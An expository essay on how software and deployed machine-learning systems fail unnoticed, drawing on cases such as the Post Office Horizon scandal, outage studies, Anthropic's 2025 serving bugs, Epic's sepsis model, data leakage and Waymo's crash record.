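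Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million for each minute its engineers spent looking for the cause, even though each wrong trade was small and easy to read in the firm's records. A slower system with the same fault might have lost only a few thousand dollars before somebody noticed. An AI agent with authority to make payments could also lose money faster than its owner can find the cause, unless an independent control stops it at a limit.

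The firm had also had a warning the previous October, when it accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

### A silent failure that its owner defended

All of these failures became obvious within hours, but errors in the Horizon accounting system went on for years while the Post Office, which used it, insisted that they were not happening. The Post Office introduced Horizon in its British branches in 2000, and the technology company Fujitsu built and operated it. The people who ran the branches, known as subpostmasters, had to count their cash and stock every four or five weeks and compare the result with Horizon's figures. If the count came up short, the subpostmaster had to pay the difference, or agree to pay it later, before the next accounting period could start (Mr Justice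 Fraser, 2019, *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*). A false shortfall therefore became the subpostmaster's debt, and the accounts looked correct again.

When subpostmasters blamed Horizon, the Post Office replied that the system was robust and that the missing money must be due to carelessness or crime. An expert witness for the Post Office argued that faults in code shared by many applications should be easy to detect, since they would affect all of those applications. But Fraser pointed out that the Callendar Square bug had lasted five years before anybody properly discovered it, even though its effects appeared "most weeks". Horizon kept an audit database for investigating discrepancies, but the two sides disagreed about when anyone should have consulted it.

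Even if Horizon's figures were nearly always correct, most of the people the Post Office accused could have been innocent. Suppose that 10,000 branches each balance their accounts 12 times a year and the software creates a false shortfall in one balance out of 1,000. If theft causes another 40 shortfalls a year, the software's 120 false ones make up three quarters of the total, although 99.9% of balances contain no software error. To judge an accusation, the Post Office needed to know how rare theft was as well as how rare bugs were.

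After 555 subpostmasters sued, the court found that Horizon had been "not remotely robust" between 2000 and 2010, though it had improved since (Henderson Chambers, *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, 2020). By the time of the ruling, courts had convicted many subpostmasters based on its figures. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at about 1,000. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, found that some senior people at the Post Office knew about bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Morning Star, *Post Office Horizon scandal*, 2025). He also found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that more than 13 may have killed themselves (BBC News, *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims*).

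No automatic safeguard would have contained this failure, because the software was running normally. The subpostmasters were best placed to notice it, but the Post Office had a financial and legal interest in disbelieving them. The wrong balances led to prison sentences, rather than just lost money and time, because the Post Office treated them as proof of guilt.

### What recurs

Several of these systems contained code or assumptions that had worked under earlier conditions. Ariane 5 inherited a routine that was safe on Ariane 4, Knight Capital kept a function it no longer used, and Cloudflare's query worked until somebody changed the permissions. Years of successful use had given people a reason not to re-examine the old code and assumptions. Rewriting the software doesn't always solve the problem, however, since the UK flight-planning software lost its useful check in a rewrite.

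In three of the cases, the software detected a problem, but its response caused most of the damage. The Ariane unit detected the oversized number and switched itself off in flight. The UK system detected an impossible route and stopped processing all flights. Cloudflare's program detected a list that was too long and crashed. Programmers seldom see these responses run because normal inputs don't trigger them. Studies of many outages suggest that poor error handling is a common problem.

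No single rule for handling errors would have helped in every case, because whether stopping is safe depends on what the system controls. The Inquiry Board thought the guidance units should have kept sending their best estimates. NATS defended the shutdown, arguing that the software could not distinguish one corrupt flight plan from many and that wrong data could endanger aircraft. The panel still thought the system should have been able to set the one plan aside. Knight Capital needed its system to stop but had no automatic way to stop it.

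As reliability theory would suggest, backups failed because they ran the same software as the systems they backed up. Ariane's two guidance units ran identical software, as did the two UK systems, because their designers had mainly been thinking about broken hardware. Identical copies share every mistake, and Knight and Leveson showed that even separately written programs share some. Diversity helped somewhat at Cloudflare, where engineers reduced the outage's impact by moving two services back to older software, even though it could not handle the bad list properly either.

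CrowdStrike also sent a bad file to every customer's machine, and Cloudflare sent one to every part of its network, without first checking that it worked on a few machines. Both have since tightened their controls, and CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages. A staged release would probably have confined its failure to a small group of customers, because the crashes began almost at once. But staged releases catch only faults that are triggered during the early stages. Knight Capital installed its new code on a few servers at a time over several days, and nothing went wrong until the first orders arrived with the reused flag. CrowdStrike had likewise released several harmless files of the new type before the one that crashed its customers' machines. A company that serves one AI model to all its customers faces the same problem, and a staged release will usually miss a fault that takes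 months to appear.

### Why these cases cannot supply a rate

Investigators choose cases for their severity, so they rarely examine systems in which the same chain of events began but someone stopped it. Reviews on a programme the size of Ariane 5 successfully deal with "literally thousands of problems and potential failures", according to the Inquiry Board, but the public record covers the one they missed.

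For the same reason, a feature that often appears in accident reports does not necessarily cause accidents. If 90% of investigated failures involve reused code, but 90% of all software also reuses code, the figure is no evidence that reuse makes failure more likely. Reuse might even make failure less likely overall, because old code has had more of its faults removed.

The UK case is unusual because the number of flight plans the system had processed is known. It collapsed once in 15 million plans, which is an extremely low failure rate, but that collapse cost between £5 and £7 for every plan the system had ever processed. These figures are based on a single event in one system.

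The selection also favours failures that are immediately obvious. Cloudflare published its account on the day of the outage, while the High Court ruled on Horizon 19 years after the Post Office introduced it, and only because hundreds of people sued.

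## Studies of many outages at once, in ordinary software and in machine-learning pipelines

To find out which causes of failure are common, researchers collect reports of many failures, usually from the bug trackers where users and developers discuss problems, and sort them by cause. They can then calculate what share of outages began with a hardware fault, for example, but not how often the software fails, because bug trackers don't record the hours when it ran without trouble.

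### Errors that the software should have survived

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) studied five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. All five are designed to keep working when individual machines fail. The bug trackers listed 17,216 failures, from which Yuan and colleagues drew a random sample of 198. They included only failures that developers had rated major or worse, and left out reports from before 2010. They also left out reports that the same person had raised and handled, since those probably came from internal testing.

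Forty-eight of the 198 failures were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost their data or their normal access to the system. In 44 of those 48 (92%), the software detected a non-fatal error, and the code for handling that error then caused the catastrophic failure. Cloudflare's outage happened the same way, when a program detected that a list was too long and crashed.

HBase splits any table region that grows past a certain size. In one example, the file system returned an unexpected error during a split, after HBase had already removed its record of the old region. The error-handling code only logged "split failed", so users lost data. The fix was to retry the split. In MapReduce, a programmer had left a log message and the comment "TODO" where the clean-up code should have been. When a rare restart triggered that code on a cluster of 4,000 machines, an administrator had to log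 in to every machine to stop the stuck programs.

Yuan and colleagues traced 35% of the catastrophic failures to trivial mistakes like these, which a reviewer could have spotted without knowing the system. Most were handlers that ignored the error or only logged it. In another 23%, the mistake was specific to the system, but any test that ran the error-handling code would have exposed it. Yuan and colleagues then wrote a simple program to search for the trivial mistakes and ran it on nine systems. It found 121 new bugs and 379 examples of bad practice, and developers confirmed or fixed 143 of them.

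Yuan and colleagues had a random sample, so they could also compare catastrophic failures with lesser ones, which accident investigators usually can't do. Bad error handling played a part in only 25% of the lesser failures. Some of that gap follows from how these systems work, since a system built to survive single errors will rarely collapse unless its recovery code fails. The percentages also don't measure how often error handling goes wrong, because nobody reports an error that the software handled correctly. The sample included only 48 catastrophic failures, so the margin of error for them can reach 14 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the whole sample.

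Three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of the failures, even though most had happened on large clusters. About three quarters of the failures occurred every time the right events happened in the right order. Those events were hard to find because 77% of the failures required more than one, such as losing contact with a machine and then starting a service, and the order usually mattered. Yuan and colleagues therefore suggest working backwards from each piece of error-handling code to a test that reaches it. Developers could do the same for an AI agent's harness before releasing it, regardless of how much they can verify about the model inside.

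### Silent failures in mature software

The catastrophic failures in that sample were mostly easy to notice. Wrong results made up 44 of the 198 failures, but Yuan and colleagues classed only one of those as catastrophic, partly because their definition was based on lost access and lost data.

*Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (Lou, Jing and Huang, 2022) examines failures in which a system violates one of its guarantees to users but keeps running normally. For example, HDFS is supposed to store copies of each block of data on more than one rack of machines, so that the data stays available if one rack fails. In one case it did this at first, but after some machines failed, all the copies of some blocks ended up on the same rack. Users could still read their files and saw no error.

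Lou and colleagues sampled bug reports from nine systems, including three of the five that Yuan and colleagues had studied. Of the 747 reports that seemed to describe failures in real use, 268 (36%) were silent. Lou and colleagues report 39%, the average of the nine systems' percentages. They examined 109 of the silent failures in depth. Developers had given 45% of these one of the two highest severity ratings, compared with 23% of all failures in the sample.

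The systems were mature, and about 90% of the failures were discovered more than two years after the first release. Most of the failures did not involve new features, as 68% violated guarantees that dated from the first stable version. In 73% of the cases, the developers already had a test that covered the violated guarantee.

ZooKeeper, for example, keeps shared records for other programs and is supposed to delete certain records when the program that created them disconnects. Lou and colleagues describe four faults that broke this guarantee in different ways. One involved two operations running at the same moment, and another involved a missing step in an error handler. A third appeared only if somebody changed the machine's clock, and it was in the code for six years before anyone found it. Developers tend to write a test for the bug they have just fixed, and such a test will miss the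 next fault that breaks the same guarantee. Reliability growth is much weaker when each repair covers so little.

In 34 cases, users explained how they had noticed the problem, and every time it was through something odd elsewhere, such as a leftover file or an error in a different request. One Cassandra user was moving data and saw deletion markers in a table from which nothing had ever been deleted. The user stopped the move in time and admitted being "quite lucky". Other users presumably never noticed their failures and so never reported them, which means the true share of silent failures is probably higher than 39%.

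Developers can catch some silent failures by checking the system while it runs. MongoDB's developers leave internal consistency checks switched on in the released software, so it crashes when a check fails. This has caused crashes for some users after upgrades, but MongoDB also had the lowest share of silent failures among the systems studied, at 20%. It is only one system, though, and may differ from the others in other ways. Lou and colleagues also built a tool that derives rules from old tests and checks them while the system runs, and it detected six of seven later failures. *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (2025) describes a newer tool that detected 15 of 20. Both figures come from known failures that researchers had reproduced, so the tools may do worse on unknown ones.

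### Healthy to the monitor, broken to the user

Large systems usually include monitors that check whether each component is working and restart or replace it if it isn't. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) defines a gray failure as a state in which a system's own monitor reports the system as healthy but at least one user finds it unhealthy.

One of their cases comes from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A driver bug gave some of its virtual machines severe trouble reaching the network. The monitor received a regular signal that these machines were running, but that signal went through the host computer, not the faulty network connection. Azure took no action until a customer complained.

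In another Azure case, a collapse began with a storage server that was short of capacity. Because of a reporting bug, the program that assigned data to servers did not have this information and kept sending data to the server, which crashed, restarted and crashed again. Eventually a monitor classed the server as beyond repair and removed it. That put more pressure on the remaining servers, and more of them failed in the same way.

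Spare parts can make gray failures worse. Suppose that a data centre has n central switches, one of which drops some of its traffic without stopping. If a request needs answers from m servers and each answer takes a random route, the chance that the request meets the bad switch is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ᵐ

With four switches and 20 servers, that is 99.7%. Adding four more switches lowers it only to 93% and doubles the number of switches that could go bad. If a switch stopped completely, the network would route traffic around it, and the extra switches would help.

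Huang and colleagues write that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents. They draw on their experience at Microsoft and give no count, so their claim is weaker evidence than the sampled studies. Their definition of gray failure is still useful for AI services, where a server can keep returning fluent answers on time while their quality declines.

### One Google pipeline over many years

Machine-learning systems contain a lot of ordinary software. A pipeline is the chain of programs that collects data, trains a model on it and puts the new version into use. Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, classified the outages of one of the largest and oldest pipelines at Google, and concluded that most had more to do with the pipeline running across many machines than with machine learning.

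Later accounts of the outages give different figures. *Demystifying ML in Production*, a later Google talk by McGlohon, attributes 30% of the outages to causes inherent to machine learning and 40% to causes inherent to distributed systems. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (Huyen, 2022) reports that 60 of 96 failures had causes not directly related to machine learning, which leaves 37.5% that did. McGlohon may be using a narrower category. Papasian and Underwood also sorted each outage twice, once as machine learning or not and once as distributed or not, so the 30% and the 40% could overlap, and the remaining 30% need not be a third kind of cause. The period is also unclear, because the original talk's title refers to "a decade of outages", its abstract mentions almost 15 years of experience, and both later accounts give 15 years.

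By any of these figures, most of the outages could have happened in a system with no model. Typical causes were a scheduler that ran jobs wrongly or a program that combined data from different sources incorrectly. This supports the expectation that many early failures of AI systems will be familiar software bugs with familiar fixes. Studies of bugs in agent software also support it.

However, a count of outages gives each one equal weight and includes only those that somebody noticed. Huyen thinks machine-learning failures can be more dangerous than ordinary software failures because they are harder to detect and fix. She also expects their share to grow as companies adopt better tools for ordinary software.

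### Why model quality is hard to monitor

When a translation program returns nothing, its operators can see the timeout, but neither they nor the users can recognize a wrong translation without knowing the right one. Sometimes the right answer arrives by itself, but too late. Huyen gives the example of fraud detection, where customers typically have one to three months to dispute a payment. A bank could lose money for that long before its records show that the model has stopped working.

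Even when the numbers do fall, the model may not be the cause. *Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021) describes a fictional online yarn shop whose customers complain of strange recommendations while its revenue drops. Engineers find nothing wrong with the model. The weather has turned warm, customers want lighter yarn, and the shop's supplier has run out of it. It is also easy to mistake human error for a real change in the data. The head of technology at a monitoring company told Huyen that human errors caused about 80% of the apparent changes in customers' data.

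Underwood adds that the public is often first to detect an incident, because quality is so hard to monitor. Companies may not have decided whose job it is to respond to quality problems, a question Underwood calls "unsolved" in *SRE for ML* (2021). The people who built a model know how it should behave, but once the model is stable, the problem often lies in the systems that run it.

### A month of degraded answers

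The three infrastructure bugs in Anthropic's Claude models in 2025 closely fit Huang and colleagues' definition. The first began on August 5, when the company's software started sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first the bug affected only 0.8% of requests. Users began to complain early that month, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Engineers deployed a fix on September 4, 30 days after the bug appeared, though it reached some cloud platforms later.

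About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Some were affected much more than others, because after one request went to a wrong server, the same user's next request was likely to go there too. Others saw no problem at all, so the complaints contradicted each other.

The second bug sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Engineers reversed the change that caused it after eight days, perhaps because the symptom was much easier to recognise. The third bug came from an attempted repair. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for a fault that occasionally dropped the most likely next token. In August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, they removed the workaround and exposed a deeper fault it had been hiding in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The same prompt could now succeed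 once and fail the next time, and the fault appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic tests its models before and after changes, but these tests missed the problems users were seeing. Tests can easily miss a bug that affects few answers. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly and a bug ruins 0.8% of its answers. Its expected score falls to about 79.4%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by 1.3 points, about twice the size of the drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, engineers would have to test each version on roughly 60,000 questions. The real drop may have been even smaller, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also prevented engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

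The company promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems. The following spring, when users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's tests and its staff's own use again failed to reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated changes had made the memory bug harder to see inside the company. When engineers later gave the faulty code and its surrounding context to Opus 4.7, then the company's newest model, it found the bug, which Opus 4.6 had missed. Better models may therefore catch more of the ordinary faults in the software that runs them.

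### Silent errors during training

Errors during training can be harder to trace, because their effects end up in the model's numbers. Developers mostly watch the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, which can keep falling while something is broken. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reproduced 20 real training errors that had raised no alarm. The paper's tool, TrainCheck, infers rules that hold during healthy training, for example that copies of the same numbers on different chips stay identical, and reports violations. It detected 18 of the 20 errors within a single training step and uncovered six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries.

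A faulty chip can also return a wrong result without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. In *Gemini* (2023), Google's team expected this to affect training every week or two. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, and Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption. That is about one case per 400 years of running a single chip, but with so many chips Meta identified one every nine days on average, and it may have missed others.

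Such an error usually does little harm. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied faulty machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. Most of the errors in the calculations were slight, but they could still lead training to different final weights, and some caused sudden jumps in the loss. Different weights do not necessarily make a model worse, but without a clean run for comparison, developers would find it hard to tell whether the model had suffered.

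### Old software under a new kind of search

Some faults can survive for decades because ordinary use rarely triggers them, and people are now finding them much faster. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that over 100,000 vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could exploit, had been recorded by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. In October alone, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year (*Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, Krebs on Security, October 2026).

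The totals include flaws in new software, so they don't show how many faults had lain hidden for years. They are also a poor measure of harm, since attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. But that share has stayed steady while the total has more than doubled, which implies the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too.

AI is finding security flaws faster than maintainers are fixing them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that, by VulnCheck's count, maintainers had fixed 217 of the flaws in Anthropic's public list of AI discoveries. Another 4,866 had been reported to them but not yet fixed.

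Urgent repairs can themselves cause outages, as CrowdStrike's faulty security update showed. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The Associated Press found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack (*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, November 2026). Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage, but the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

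One confirmed case is too few to show that patching has become a major cause of outages. Adams concluded that most users do better to wait for a problem than to install every fix. That holds when only accidents trigger a rare fault, but it is now harder to rely on because an attacker with the same AI tools can look for the fault and trigger it on purpose. A company that delays a patch to test it properly therefore also leaves its systems open to attack for longer.

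## Deployed models checked against what happened

Comparing a deployed model's predictions with the real outcomes can reveal failures that were never recorded in a bug tracker. The comparison also includes the model's correct predictions, so researchers can calculate how often it fails.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About a third of the people who die in American hospitals have it. Its early signs are vague, so doctors often recognise it late. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose medical-records software runs in more than half of American hospitals, released a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis several times an hour and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

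Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with what happened to patients during 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019. They defined sepsis much as federal health agencies do, and counted only the scores from before a patient met that definition. Their main measure was how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't, which random scores would do 50% of the time. Epic's information sheet listed 76% to 83% for the model, but Singh and colleagues measured 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

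At the hospital's chosen setting, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged went on to develop sepsis. The model was supposed to help patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, but it flagged just 183 of them.

Epic had used a different definition of sepsis, and the model did better by that definition, so Singh did not accuse the company of miscalculating. When a later Michigan study criticised the model, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using it in other ways had published evidence that it helped patients. A randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department gives this some support. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found that patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours if staff saw the model's alerts, and 3.0 hours if they didn't.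 A model that ranks patients poorly may still be useful if its alerts prompt busy staff to check a patient again.

### How it could fail without anyone noticing

The trouble began with how Epic labelled its training data. It used hospital bills to decide which past patients had sepsis, but hospitals bill differently, and bills are a poor guide to who was really ill. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the moment when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Both were convenient proxies for what Epic wanted to predict. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

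The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders. When a doctor who suspected sepsis ordered antibiotics, the order would raise the score, and the model would appear to have predicted the diagnosis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested how much of the model's accuracy came from this. They measured the accuracy over 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, each time discarding more of the later scores.

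| Scores counted | Patients ranked correctly | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 87% | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 62% | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 47% | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these stays, so the alerts in the last row were about as accurate as picking patients at random. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had started tests or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis. A hospital that judged the model by its scores over the whole stay would have thought it was good, but most of that accuracy came too late to be useful.

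The model then moved to new hospitals. Epic had built it from more than 400,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation, and Michigan's was not one of them. The model later did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses at once (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). The software returned a number between 0 and 100 at every hospital, with no error message where its predictions were less accurate.

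Hospital staff also got no immediate feedback when the model missed a case, because the screen showed a low score, as it would for a healthy patient. A doctor might diagnose sepsis hours or days later, but would have no reason to look up the old score. When the model flagged somebody the doctor already suspected, it seemed to be working. Staff did see the false alarms, but people expect those from any early-warning tool. Somebody had to compare thousands of scores with patients' outcomes to find out how many cases the model missed, and many hospitals install such tools without ever doing this.

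Using a model can also distort the evidence of its accuracy. An alert for sepsis may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Because some definitions of sepsis count those orders as part of the diagnosis, the alert can make its own prediction more likely to be counted as correct.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The old version ranked patients correctly 65% to 84% of the time, depending on the health system, and the new one 82% to 92%. Recorded rates of sepsis did not rise after the switch, which suggests that the new alerts did not lead to many of the diagnoses.

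The new version lost just one to three percentage points when Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before staff had acted. This suggests that the old version's larger drop in the Michigan results was avoidable, even though early scores rest on less information and any model might do worse on them.

The new version still has serious limits. With alerts at each system set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. The score threshold needed to catch that many cases ranged from 14 to 37 across systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected or overwhelm its staff with false alarms. At Michigan, about 30% of patients with sepsis did not get a reliable score in time because they met the definition of sepsis in their first hour, before a routine blood count was ready.

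A hospital can find out much of this before anyone relies on the model. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version at nine hospitals for over five months without showing clinicians the scores, so the model couldn't influence the outcomes it was predicting. It ranked patients correctly 85% to 94% of the time, because even once the outcomes were known, its accuracy depended on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used.

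In August 2025, four years after Singh and colleagues published their results on the silent failure, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version.

### Leakage in published research

Kamran and colleagues describe the sepsis model's problem as label leakage, a kind of data leakage. Data leakage occurs when information that should be available only in the test gets into a model's training or inputs. The model then does well in the test for reasons that won't hold in use.

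In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan gathered reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage in a total of 294 papers. Their running list later grew to 648 papers in 30 fields. Sometimes the same records appeared in both the training data and the test data. Sometimes an input gave away the answer, as when a model meant to predict high blood pressure was given data on whether patients took drugs for it.

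Kapoor and Narayanan also reworked several studies that predicted civil wars. The studies had reported that complex machine-learning models greatly outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method. In one study, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so the filled-in values contained information about the answers. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected errors like this, the complex models did no better than logistic regression.

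Kapoor and Narayanan drew the 648 papers from cases where somebody had looked for leakage and found it, so the total is not a failure rate, and nobody knows how many papers would pass the same check. But leakage nearly always makes a model look better than it is. Language models are exposed to it too, since the text they train on may contain the test questions. People who forecast an AI system's failures from its test scores should therefore expect that when the scores are misleading, they will usually be too high.

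### Flu forecasts and house prices

Two older cases show how much the speed of feedback matters. Google Flu Trends, which started in 2008, estimated how many people had flu from Google searches. Its engineers had searched 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some terms match by chance, and others match only because they also peak in winter, like searches about high school basketball. The engineers removed such terms when they spotted them, but the model still missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which started outside the normal flu season.

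Google revised the model, and its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. At one point it predicted more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the official figures showed. Google had meanwhile changed its search page to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses, which probably led more people without flu to search for it. The official figures came out about two weeks late, so anybody could have checked the estimates against them, but the error became widely known only in 2013. By then, a simple projection from three-week-old official figures gave better estimates.

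Zillow, an American property website, used price forecasts to decide what to pay for houses it meant to resell quickly. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It then wrote off $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for every home it bought that quarter, because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It closed its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

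Zillow's pricing errors may have cost it more because sellers could choose which offers to accept. Suppose a model values half of all houses $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low. Its errors average out to zero, but owners who know what their houses are worth will accept mainly the high offers, so the buyer loses nearly $20,000 per purchase on average. The same thing could happen to a firm whose AI agent negotiates with well-informed people. Zillow discovered its mistake within months because it had to sell the houses, but a hospital can use a poor sepsis model indefinitely without a financial loss that exposes the problem.

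### How far a driverless car must drive

Crashes are much easier to count than missed diagnoses, and driverless cars have the best exposure data of any learned system that can kill people. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how many miles such cars would need to drive to prove themselves. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, cars would have to cover

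3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about twelve and a half years.

That only shows that the cars are about as safe as people. If they were 20% safer, demonstrating it would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet, because the testers would need enough deaths to tell the two rates apart. Injuries are roughly 70 times as common as deaths, so the same comparison for injuries would take about 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before selling them.

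### The Waymo record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, expanded city by city and counted crashes as it went. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports that, in the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, puts the difference at 841 crashes. Together, the two figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

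Waymo's 271 million miles comfortably exceed Kalra and Paddock's requirement for injuries, and the measured difference is far larger than the 20% they were trying to detect. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the human rate they used, that distance would produce about three deaths, so even a record of no deaths would only just support the claim that Waymo's cars are no deadlier. It is also hard to decide which fatal crashes to count against Waymo. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped traffic, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car.

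Waymo has an interest in the result, so outside checks matter. The best one comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal government, including minor scrapes that human drivers wouldn't normally report. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the crash descriptions and kept only the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

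The average hides large differences between cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its rate was 4% higher than for humans. The comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage, since people fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. But it may also overstate the advantage, because driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The study contains no evidence about freeways, which Waymo's cars did not use without a driver during that period.

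Teoh and colleagues still depended on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate how often their cars crash.

### Three failures in unusual situations

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. According to Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, the software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and failed to recognise that a person was under the car. The car was designed to pull over after a minor collision, so it drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. As with the Ariane rocket, the software detected a problem and its response caused much of the harm.

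Cruise made things worse by showing regulators the video without pointing out the dragging, and it later admitted to filing a false report about the crash. California suspended its permits within weeks, the company recalled all 950 of its cars, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024. Cruise estimated in the recall notice that a similar crash might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so a clean record before the crash would have been weak evidence that the fault was absent.

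On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo wrote a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but that so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed. No Waymo car crashed, but some blocked traffic while they waited, and Waymo suspended its service until the next day.

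Waymo's cars failed repeatedly on California freeways in 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars entered a stretch of Highway 101 that was closed for construction, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrections. Safety problems had already stopped Waymo's freeway rides in the state once that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets too. It said the incidents near the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries.

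### How a good average can hide correlated failures

This is consistent with the crash statistics, because the 82% figure covers only crashes that injure someone. It leaves out a car that blocks a junction or drives into an empty construction zone, even if the next car to enter one might kill a road worker.

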